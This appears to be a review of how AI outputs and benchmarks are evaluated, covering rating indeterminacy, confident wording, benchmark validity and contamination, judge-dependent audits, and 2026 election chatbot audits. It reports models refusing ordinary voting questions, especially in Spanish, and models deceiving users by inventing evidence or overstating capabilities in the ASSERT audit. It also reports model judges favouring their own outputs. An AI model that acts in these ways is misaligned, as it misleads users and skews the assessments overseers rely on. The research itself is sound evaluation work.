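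### Texts with more than one defensible rating

A single rater may also find two ratings equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) write in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can happen because the rater lacks context or because the definition of the quality is incomplete. Most studies still make the rater choose one rating.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a reply is fluent. Forty consider only "yes" reasonable, 30 consider only "no" reasonable, and 30 could defend either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, 55 people answer "yes". Now suppose a model judge's assessments of the reply, over many runs, split in the same proportions, but the judge always outputs "no" when either answer is defensible. It then outputs "yes" in only 40% of runs. The judge and the people appear to disagree, although they differ only in how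 they settle the cases where either answer is defensible.

Guerdan and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the raters' full views from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when several ratings fit. They recommend adding an option such as "maybe", with a clear rule for using it, or letting raters select every rating they consider reasonable. In the example, 70 people would include "yes" and 60 would include "no". An auditor could then decide openly whether doubtful replies should pass.

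One study tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including fluency and relevance in SummEval. The models differed widely in how they settled doubtful cases on fluency. When a model had chosen a negative rating, the chance that it would also have accepted a positive one was about 10% for one model and 53% for another. In one comparison, choosing the judge by a common measure of agreement added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

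Across the 11 tasks, the usual method sometimes selected a judge that performed 30% worse than the one chosen by the researchers' method. These figures depend partly on simulation, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of values for how people settle doubtful cases. They found that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 texts worked almost as well as having the full set, so an auditor could measure how people settle doubtful cases instead of assuming it.

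### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Readers are a natural standard for whether text is easy to read, but their impressions are a poor guide to whether it is true. According to research summarised in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), people often treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. This made some sense when polished writing took effort, but a language model can write polished text just as easily when the content is false.

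Most of the experiments vary how confident a text sounds. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about an image. Some explanations left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented detail. The researchers assigned the tone at random, using words such as "might" to hedge and "definitely" to sound confident.

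| Tone | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

In a model that accounted for error type, a confident tone lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. The confident tone had no significant effect on trust or agreement with the judgement. The percentages in the table appear to include explanations with no planted error, so some of those reports were false alarms. People noticed 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the missing steps, which suggests that untrained raters may overlook gaps in an otherwise coherent text.

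Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. In one experiment, they varied the length of the explanation and whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People gave higher estimates when explanations were longer or more confident. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, which was not a meaningful difference.

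Hedging is useful if it appears where the AI is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their estimate of the AI's chance of being correct fell by 17 points. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedging, the AI hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and the changes in acceptance were not statistically significant.

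The ordinary wording of a model's answers gives readers little help in telling which ones are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but so few answers contained hedges that using them to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

#### The effect on people hired as raters

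Confident wording can also distort the ratings that auditors use as a standard. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less assertive. Compared with the researchers' own annotations, crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive replies than in cautious ones. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although better replies may simply have sounded more assertive.

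Hosking and colleagues also showed some raters a reply that had been written for a different question. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though swapping the question did not change whether its claims were true. One visible fault can therefore lower a reply's scores for other qualities.

Readers sometimes reward accuracy over readability. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people an English text beside a version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Some people saw an easy-to-read version that lost much of the content, and others saw one that kept more of it. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale, a medium effect (Hedges' *g* = 0.57). For passages from Marcus Aurelius' *Meditations*,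 the difference was only 0.02 points (*g* = 0.01).

So people didn't prefer the easier version in either case, but with the difficult text they didn't rate the more faithful version higher. The comparison is limited because Mao and colleagues tested the two versions at different times, used only two texts at each level and asked for a single overall rating. The simple and difficult texts also differed in genre and age.

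A text can seem more polished even as it loses information. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3 Flash relay a short news story 100 times, with each copy of the model seeing only the previous message. On average, fewer than 9 of the story's 26 details survived, and hedges and quotations were among the first to disappear. Across their experiments, people found relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals but recalled the facts less well, no doubt partly because the relayed texts contained fewer facts.

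None of these experiments changed fluency while keeping content, length and tone the same, so the size of the effect of fluency alone remains uncertain. But the evidence on tone is strong enough that auditors should have different people judge accuracy and fluency, and give those judging accuracy a source to check against. A single score for "quality" could rise just because a system has started to sound more certain.

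### Relevance and the asker's purpose

Relevance differs from fluency because a rater cannot judge it from the text alone. A business traveller who wants the fastest route, a student who wants the cheapest and someone else who wants the one with the lowest emissions could all ask, "What is the best way to get from London to Paris?" A reply that compares air fares is relevant to the student but may be of little use to the other two.

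An auditor who did not ask the question has to guess its purpose. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer the speaker's intent. Adding expert raters doesn't supply the missing context. If they all assume that the traveller wants speed, they will agree but still misjudge the reply the student received.

SummEval's raters had a similar problem when deciding which content was important, because an investor and a local resident may need different facts from an article about a factory closure. This may be one reason the experts agreed less about relevance than about the other qualities.

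The models' replies also rely on guesses, which usually go unstated. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked a detail needed to identify their subject. Of the 471 replies that attempted an answer, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52% were wrong. If a rater makes the same guess, the reply will seem relevant even when the asker meant something else.

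Auditors can reduce the guesswork by recording a purpose with each question, such as "a student looking for the cheapest route". They can then show the purpose to the raters but not to the model, which wouldn't be given it in ordinary use. But an invented purpose may not represent what real users want. A company that deploys a chatbot can do better by asking some users what they needed and whether they got it. If the purpose is unknown, raters can mark every reading of the question that the reply would satisfy, following Guerdan and colleagues' approach.

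### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers need more datasets in which separate groups rate the same texts. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found that only SummEval allowed a full comparison of panels on individual texts. Some of the others had merged the ratings or removed the record of who gave them. Two versions of DICES, a collection of safety ratings, kept their groups separate, but all the replies came from one model, so nobody could test whether a panel distinguished between systems.

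A better dataset would include experts, crowd workers and people who had asked the questions for their own reasons, all with the same instructions and the same number of rounds. Researchers could also randomly assign some experts and some crowd workers to a second round with visible scores, which would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of discussion.

Even then, comparing ratings would show only where the groups differ. To find out whose ratings are the better standard, researchers would have to test which ones predict successful use. They could ask new readers of a summary questions about the article and time their answers. Freitag and colleagues note that translation researchers have already used reading comprehension tests in this way. For advice about a public service, researchers could record whether people chose the right form and whether they had to ask again.

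If experts' coherence ratings predicted readers' comprehension better than crowd workers' ratings did, auditors would have a reason to prefer experts for that kind of text. Experts may not be the better judges of relevance, because the person asking the question knows something they do not. Users' own ratings would also need to be checked against outcomes, since someone may be pleased with a clear, confident answer about how to fill in a form and later have the form rejected.

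## Whether a benchmark score measures what its name says

A test can measure something other than the quality in its name, even if everyone agrees on whose judgement to use. A model that scores 90% on a "factuality" benchmark has satisfied the grading rule on 90% of the questions, but its answers may not be 90% accurate in ordinary use, because users may ask different questions and the answer key may contain mistakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that each conclusion people draw from a score depends on its own conditions, which they need to state and check. A score may be enough to show that one model does better than another on a particular test, but not to predict how often either will mislead people.

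### Two checks from psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem with qualities such as openness to experience, which nobody can measure directly. They call such a quality a construct. Construct validity is how far a test's results reflect the construct in its name. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine two parts of it together:

- Convergent validity means that different tests of the same quality agree.
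- Discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities agree less.

Suppose that people and a model judge both score the same answers for accuracy and fluency. That gives two accuracy tests and two fluency tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Accuracy (people) | Accuracy (judge) | Fluency (people) | Fluency (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (people) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
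| Accuracy (judge) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fluency (people) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fluency (judge) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |

Scores from the two accuracy tests correlate fairly well (0.60), as do scores from the two fluency tests (0.50). People distinguish the two qualities, since their accuracy and fluency scores correlate at only 0.20. But the judge's accuracy scores correlate more strongly with its fluency scores (0.70) than with people's accuracy scores. The judge may be rating answers as more accurate because they are fluent. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this pattern in *Evaluation Metrics* as a sign of method bias, in which a score depends heavily on who or what produced it. Scores from SummEval's crowd workers would fail the discriminant check because they barely distinguish the four qualities.

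A low correlation can also come from noise. The expected correlation between two tests is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If those are 0.64 and 0.81, the limit is 0.72, even when both tests measure the same quality.

Two accuracy tests can agree because their answer keys repeat the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they measure accuracy. Accuracy and fluency scores can also rise together because better models are better at both, so a correlation doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

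### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark builders address these problems. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality under test | 78.2% |
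| Used exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that the papers gave, 47.8% were contested, so a reader could accept a benchmark's score but disagree that it measures what it is named for. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to reply in a structured format such as JSON. A correct answer in the wrong format could lower a model's score for knowledge. Borrowing questions from existing tests can also limit what a score shows. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score there doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

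Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the quality they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative questions, state the limits of reused data, prepare for questions to leak into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. As an example, they assess GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and consider it generally valid for that subject but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of "logical reasoning".

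A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, so these counts measure reporting more than quality. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them assessed. The search stopped at 2024 and covered only conference papers, so it missed newer company benchmarks such as the FACTS suite.

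### Whether the scores support the names

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are named for. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, including knowledge, reasoning, summarization and bias. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If benchmarks measure what their names say, two knowledge benchmarks should rank models more alike than a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark.

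Rankings on tests of the same capability generally correlated no more strongly than rankings on tests of different capabilities. Summarization was the exception, but the study had only two summarization benchmarks. Both used ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and none of the other 46 benchmarks did, so the scoring rule may explain the exception.

Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how closely two benchmarks' rankings would match, and found that sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or a model judge) mattered more than sharing a concept. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a model judge and all the others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped predict the match. An auditor who scores coherence and relevance with the same judge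 should therefore expect the two sets of scores to be similar.

They also found that BBQ, the social bias test that Encarnación and colleagues used to compare ChatGPT's website with its API, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. By contrast, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests fitted its own label much better than any capability label, so the method can detect a distinct concept when there is one.

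The weak separation between capabilities could reflect differences in model size rather than flaws in the benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also had no benchmarks for fluency or coherence, so their findings apply to those qualities only by analogy.

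#### Separating capabilities from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to deal with model size directly. The starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden qualities from test scores:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, *L* contains the weight of each capability in each test, and *e* is error. A capability should have a large weight in any two tests of it (convergent validity) and a smaller weight in a test of something else (discriminant validity).

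Kearns analysed 4,395 models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. A single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was related to model size. Calling this factor "general intelligence" might therefore largely be describing how big the models were. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences the capabilities and each capability raises scores along an S-shaped curve. Its three main factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The largest had most weight in simple tasks such as counting objects, and the smallest of the three in tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

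This seems to be due more to the curve than to the allowance for size, since a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). When predicting scores on tasks it had not seen, Kearns' model also had a lower average error than an established method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. Auditors can use the approach to test whether several benchmarks measure the same construct, though all 19 tasks were multiple choice and none concerned the quality of written text.

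### Faults that separate the score from the quality

A benchmark can have a sensible name and design and still give misleading scores. The usual faults affect scores and rankings differently:

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or ambiguous question | Lowers them | Narrows real gaps and can reorder systems |
| Grading that accepts wrong answers | Raises them | Favours systems that make those mistakes |
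| Test questions in the training data | Raises them | Can reorder systems that saw different amounts |
| Tuning to a known test | Raises them | Favours developers who tune more |
| Saturation | No consistent direction | Leaves the order at the top largely to chance |

#### Wrong and ambiguous questions

One question in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, is what kind of place a painting of the Annunciation was made for. The answer key gives "royal palace", but the painting is a fresco by Fra Angelico in a Florentine convent, so a model that correctly chooses "religious institution" is marked wrong.

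*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found this error using an AI agent that reads a benchmark's questions, answer keys and grading code. The agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 8,819 (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%. A fault was major if, for example, even an expert could not work out what answer the grader required. The rate was 13% in mathematics, where answers are usually numbers, and about 42% in both medicine and safety.

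Some of the agent's findings are wrong, and it also misses faults. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and judged 91% at least partly correct. In Terminal-Bench 2, a test of computer tasks, the agent fully identified 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had found independently. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 25.7%. Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with subjective grading, so the figure doesn't cover tests of fluency or coherence.

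Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score that a fully accurate model can get. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw them in training, so the model with the highest score may not be the most accurate.

Removing faulty questions can change a benchmark's ranking considerably. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. When Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor fault, the top three systems kept their places, but of two systems that had originally scored only two points apart, one rose from 15th to 7th and the other fell from 5th to 13th. The systems in the new top 15 scored 11 to 13 points higher than before. That rise alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty, because removing difficult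 tasks would also raise scores. The agent that flagged the faults had seen records of attempts at the tasks, so it might just have flagged the ones that systems failed. Wang and colleagues checked and found that it had also flagged many tasks that systems passed.

#### Questions seen in training

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in training data even when developers act in good faith. Researchers call this contamination.

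If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and has an accuracy of *a* on the rest, its score is:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's answers scores 68%. It would rank above a model with a true accuracy of 65% that has memorised none.

Contamination is rarely this simple, because a model may have seen a discussion of a question or a close variant of it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that scores reflect a mixture of memorised text, generalisation from similar examples and reliance on surface patterns. Sensitivity to changes in wording increased with the level of contamination. An auditor can therefore test for contamination by rewording the questions and checking whether the score falls, although it may also fall because the model handles unusual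 phrasing badly.

#### Tuning to a known test

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without training on its questions. They try many techniques and keep the ones that raise the score, so over time their methods become suited to that test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares the result to an examination system, in which scores are used for publicity and for choosing what to deploy. Developers have a stronger incentive to prepare for the test when more depends on the score.

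Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. A developer who publishes only that score overstates the model's accuracy by about three points. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of AI models.

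#### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has achieved, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with its uncertainty:

saturation = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

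The count of saturated benchmarks depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. For a test of 2,500 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 89%, their method uses 50 as the number of questions and gives a saturation value of 0.77, which they class as high. With all 2,500 questions in the formula, the value is almost zero. Changing this setting left only 18% of the 60 benchmarks in the same category but barely changed their order from most to least saturated, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

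Saturation on a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task. But if all the leading models score about 90% because a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, their scores don't show how far they can still improve. An auditor has to read the remaining errors to find out which is the case.

### Private questions, item audits and several tests

Keeping questions private protects them from contamination and makes them harder to tune for, but models can still improve until they answer them, so privacy doesn't prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets had little effect on saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion. Questions chosen by experts resisted saturation better.

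Outsiders can't check benchmark questions that builders keep secret. Wang and colleagues could find the "royal palace" error only because MMMU-Pro is public. Builders who keep questions private can still allow some checking by letting an independent auditor inspect them, or by publishing each set after they retire it.

New questions avoid some of this trade-off. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about an event after its training, which is one advantage of the daily news questions that Suzgun and colleagues used. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score doesn't show whether a model has changed unless some of the same models are tested on both sets.

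Auditing a benchmark's individual questions corrects errors in the answer key, as Haas and colleagues did for SimpleQA, but does not remove contamination. It can also introduce bias if the auditor checks only the questions that a favoured model got wrong. Checking every question, or a random sample, avoids this.

Reporting several tests guards against the weaknesses of any one of them if the others don't share those weaknesses. Three multiple-choice accuracy benchmarks provide less protection than one multiple-choice test, one with free-form answers and one that checks claims against a document. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3.5 reported 40 language benchmark results, and shows that a few of a model's scores can help predict the others, so the 40 results are far from 40 independent pieces of evidence. An auditor could also use such predictions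 to decide when to investigate contamination or tuning, for example when a model does much better on one famous benchmark than its other scores would suggest.

### Predicting errors in use

None of these remedies shows that a better score means fewer errors for users. Showing this requires evidence of predictive validity, which is how well test scores predict results outside the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes judging AI agents by how well their rank on known tasks predicts their rank on new ones. It cites competitions in which rankings changed between the public and hidden tests, and sets out a pilot study to try the idea.

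Predicting how chatbots rank is easier than predicting how often they err. Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice scores ranked the chatbots in the same order as their free-form answers did, but greatly understated how often those answers would be wrong.

To settle whether a particular benchmark measures what its name says, researchers could first record the scores of a range of deployed systems. They would then draw a random sample of real questions from each system's logs, with users' permission, and have people grade the answers without knowing the scores. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, they would need to grade roughly 1,800 answers per system. They could then compare the systems' rankings and error rates on the benchmark with those in real use. The companies that run the systems hold the logs, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

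The graders should also record how serious each error is. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks that mark answers only right or wrong, because the size of an error matters a great deal in real use. Two chatbots could both be wrong 5% of the time, one about film dates and the other about deadlines for benefit claims. The same study could test coherence and relevance scores if the graders also recorded whether people understood the answer and whether it met their need. The researchers would have to repeat the study as models changed, since a benchmark that predicted errors well for one generation could stop predicting them well once developers tuned the next generation to it.

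## How far the reported rate depends on the auditor's choices

Even with suitable raters and a valid test, an auditor has to decide which questions to ask, which products to include, how strictly to grade and what counts as a failure. Two competent auditors can choose differently and so publish different failure rates for the same system. Auditors and developers disagree about how much of a reported rate comes from these choices.

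### One system under different audits

To measure the effect of such choices, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, repeated one audit many times and changed part of the method each time. ASSERT is a Microsoft tool, which the company released in August 2026, that runs an audit from a written specification:

1. The researchers describe the behaviour they want to measure and the product they are testing. A language model drafts a detailed definition, and the researchers edit it.
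2. The definition becomes a rubric, which includes how much evidence a judge needs before it records a fault.
3. The researchers choose the situations to test, and a language model writes the test cases.
4. Another model, the simulated user, holds a conversation with the system under audit.
5. A model judge marks the conversation on every criterion that applies. One failed criterion fails the whole conversation.
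6. ASSERT reports the share of conversations that passed.

The case study measured deception, such as inventing evidence or overstating what the system can do, and not the quality of the text. Grok 4.3 wrote 120 scenarios and played the user in six-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5 also acting as the judge, 82% of the conversations passed. The researchers then varied the method:

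| What changed | Share of GPT-5.5's conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same conversations, judged five more times) | 81–83% |
| Nothing (new conversations from the same scenarios) | 82–87% |
| Dialogue setup | 77% when the user stated something false, 87% when the user requested something official |
| Simulated user | 82% with Grok 4.3, over 90% with GPT-5.5 |
| Judge | 80% with Claude Opus 4.7, 82% with GPT-5.5, 95% with Grok 4.3 |
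| Evidence bar | About 80% if any plausible evidence counted, over 90% if only unambiguous evidence did |

The first two rows show how much the rate varies by chance, and the choice of judge changed it much more. The evidence that the dialogue setup affects the rate is weaker, because each of the four setups had only about 30 conversations. The gap between 77% and 87% is about three conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

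Similar pass rates can also hide differences in which conversations pass. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share of conversations but gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120. Of the 36 conversations that at least one model failed, both failed only 10. Their kappa was about 0.30, which is low. Claude more often failed conversations for mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often failed them for literal factual lapses.

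#### Changes in rank

Fogliato and colleagues also audited Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and had all three models judge all three sets of conversations. The table gives the share that passed:

| System under audit | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

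GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge and last when Grok 4.3 was the judge. Two of the three judges ranked their own model first, which is consistent with some earlier studies that found judges favor their own outputs.

GPT-5.5 leads Claude by 18 points when GPT-5.5 is the judge, but trails by 17 when Claude is. With 120 conversations per system, neither gap is likely to be due to chance, so a significance test would not have revealed that the result depends on the judge. More conversations would make both results more precise without showing which judge was right.

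Fogliato and colleagues recommend naming the judge and repeating the audit with reasonable alternatives, a practice called multiverse analysis. If the alternatives change the rates by more than the gap between two systems, that gap should probably not decide which one to release. The researchers accept that the auditor still has to choose which alternatives are reasonable. For example, if people's ratings showed that Grok 4.3 missed obvious deception, an auditor could drop it as a judge. That would narrow the range of rates, but GPT-5.5 and Claude would still rank the systems differently.

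#### What carries over to text quality

These effects may differ in size in other audits. Deciding whether a reply is deceptive takes more judgement than deciding whether it gives the right date, so judges may agree more about simple facts. But accuracy scores can vary just as much, as they did when *FactBench* applied four claim-checking methods to the same prompts.

The number of criteria can also change the rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each criterion 1% of the time, independently of the others. It will then fail a faultless output with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, where *k* is the number of criteria. That is about 5% with five criteria and 10% with ten. An auditor who splits "badly organised" into several separate faults may therefore report a lower pass rate for coherence on the same texts. This affects any audit that fails an output for a single fault, including the EBU's count of answers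 with at least one significant issue.

### Two audits of voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups audited what chatbots told people about voting. They published very different figures.

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research group, collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots in June. They asked each chatbot 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary questions, such as whether the user could vote by mail, and five contained a false or disputed claim. For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources. They used a language model to look for possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the replies.

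A non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), commissioned the other audit. The group's founder announced the results a week before NPR covered the audit on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes more than 150,000 answers from seven products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

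| Audit | Answers | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISD | Ordinary questions in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| ISD | Ordinary questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| ISD | Ordinary questions in Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| IFPG | Voting logistics, October sample | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| IFPG | Voting logistics, October sample | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
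| IFPG | All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG | All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

#### Definitions of failure

Most of the gap between ISD's 29% and IFPG's 13.9% comes from incomplete answers, which only ISD's figure includes. Without them, ISD's rate is 12%. A reply that gives the correct rule but omits the deadline is accurate. Its fault is closer to a lack of relevance, because it leaves out something the question called for.

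The two groups also disagree about which answers could mislead a voter. ISD includes all of its outdated and inaccurate answers, which gives a rate of 12%. IFPG includes only answers with errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Fewer than half of the outdated or inaccurate answers in its sample meet that test, which gives a rate of 5.9%. But ISD's grading guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. On that definition, the share of risky answers would be 29%.

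#### Products

The 12% and 13.9% rates are similar partly by luck, because only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appeared in both audits. ISD also tested Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark, while IFPG also tested Copilot, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search products.

An average over several products depends heavily on which products the auditor includes. On voting questions, IFPG found that Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, leaving out Claude and Copilot would lower the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%. In ISD's audit, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four chatbots scored between 61% and 66%.

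#### Questions and dates

ISD chose states with recent changes to their rules, ongoing lawsuits or a history of controversy, and warns that its results don't estimate nationwide performance. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio. In Arizona, voters whose signatures don't match the record used to have five business days after the election to fix the problem. For 2026 they have five calendar days, and every chatbot except Gemini gave the old rule. An auditor who chose only states with stable rules would probably have reported a lower rate.

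The reported rate also depends on how directly a question asks about a rule. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and four of those explained the signature check. An audit with only direct questions would suggest that chatbots usually explain the rule.

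ISD collected its answers in June, and IFPG's sample is from October. Companies could have updated their products between those months, and officials could have changed the rules or their websites, so a difference between the two audits can't show whether chatbots improved.

#### Refusals

As with benchmarks, the error rate also depends on whether the auditor's total includes questions that the chatbot didn't answer. IFPG found that 32% of replies to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

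A product can change form during an audit. CyberScoop reported that States United Democracy Center, another US non-profit, collected nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds of testing. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's product began replacing written summaries with lists of links in early February 2026, apparently more often for election questions. A list of links contains no false sentences but doesn't answer the question.

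#### Headline figures

The reported rate also depends on which figure is publicised. Nix (2026) reported in TIME's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated, which matches ISD's wider definition rather than its 12% figure. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent". That figure is a maximum, so it can't be compared with ISD's or IFPG's averages.

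Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) has the widest gap between two figures from one study. It reports research by the company Forum AI, in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections, but just under 36% of the answers contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore failed without a factual error, and graders are likely to disagree more about bias and sources than about facts.

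### The companies' objections

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the story and includes the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and website responses and found them similar.

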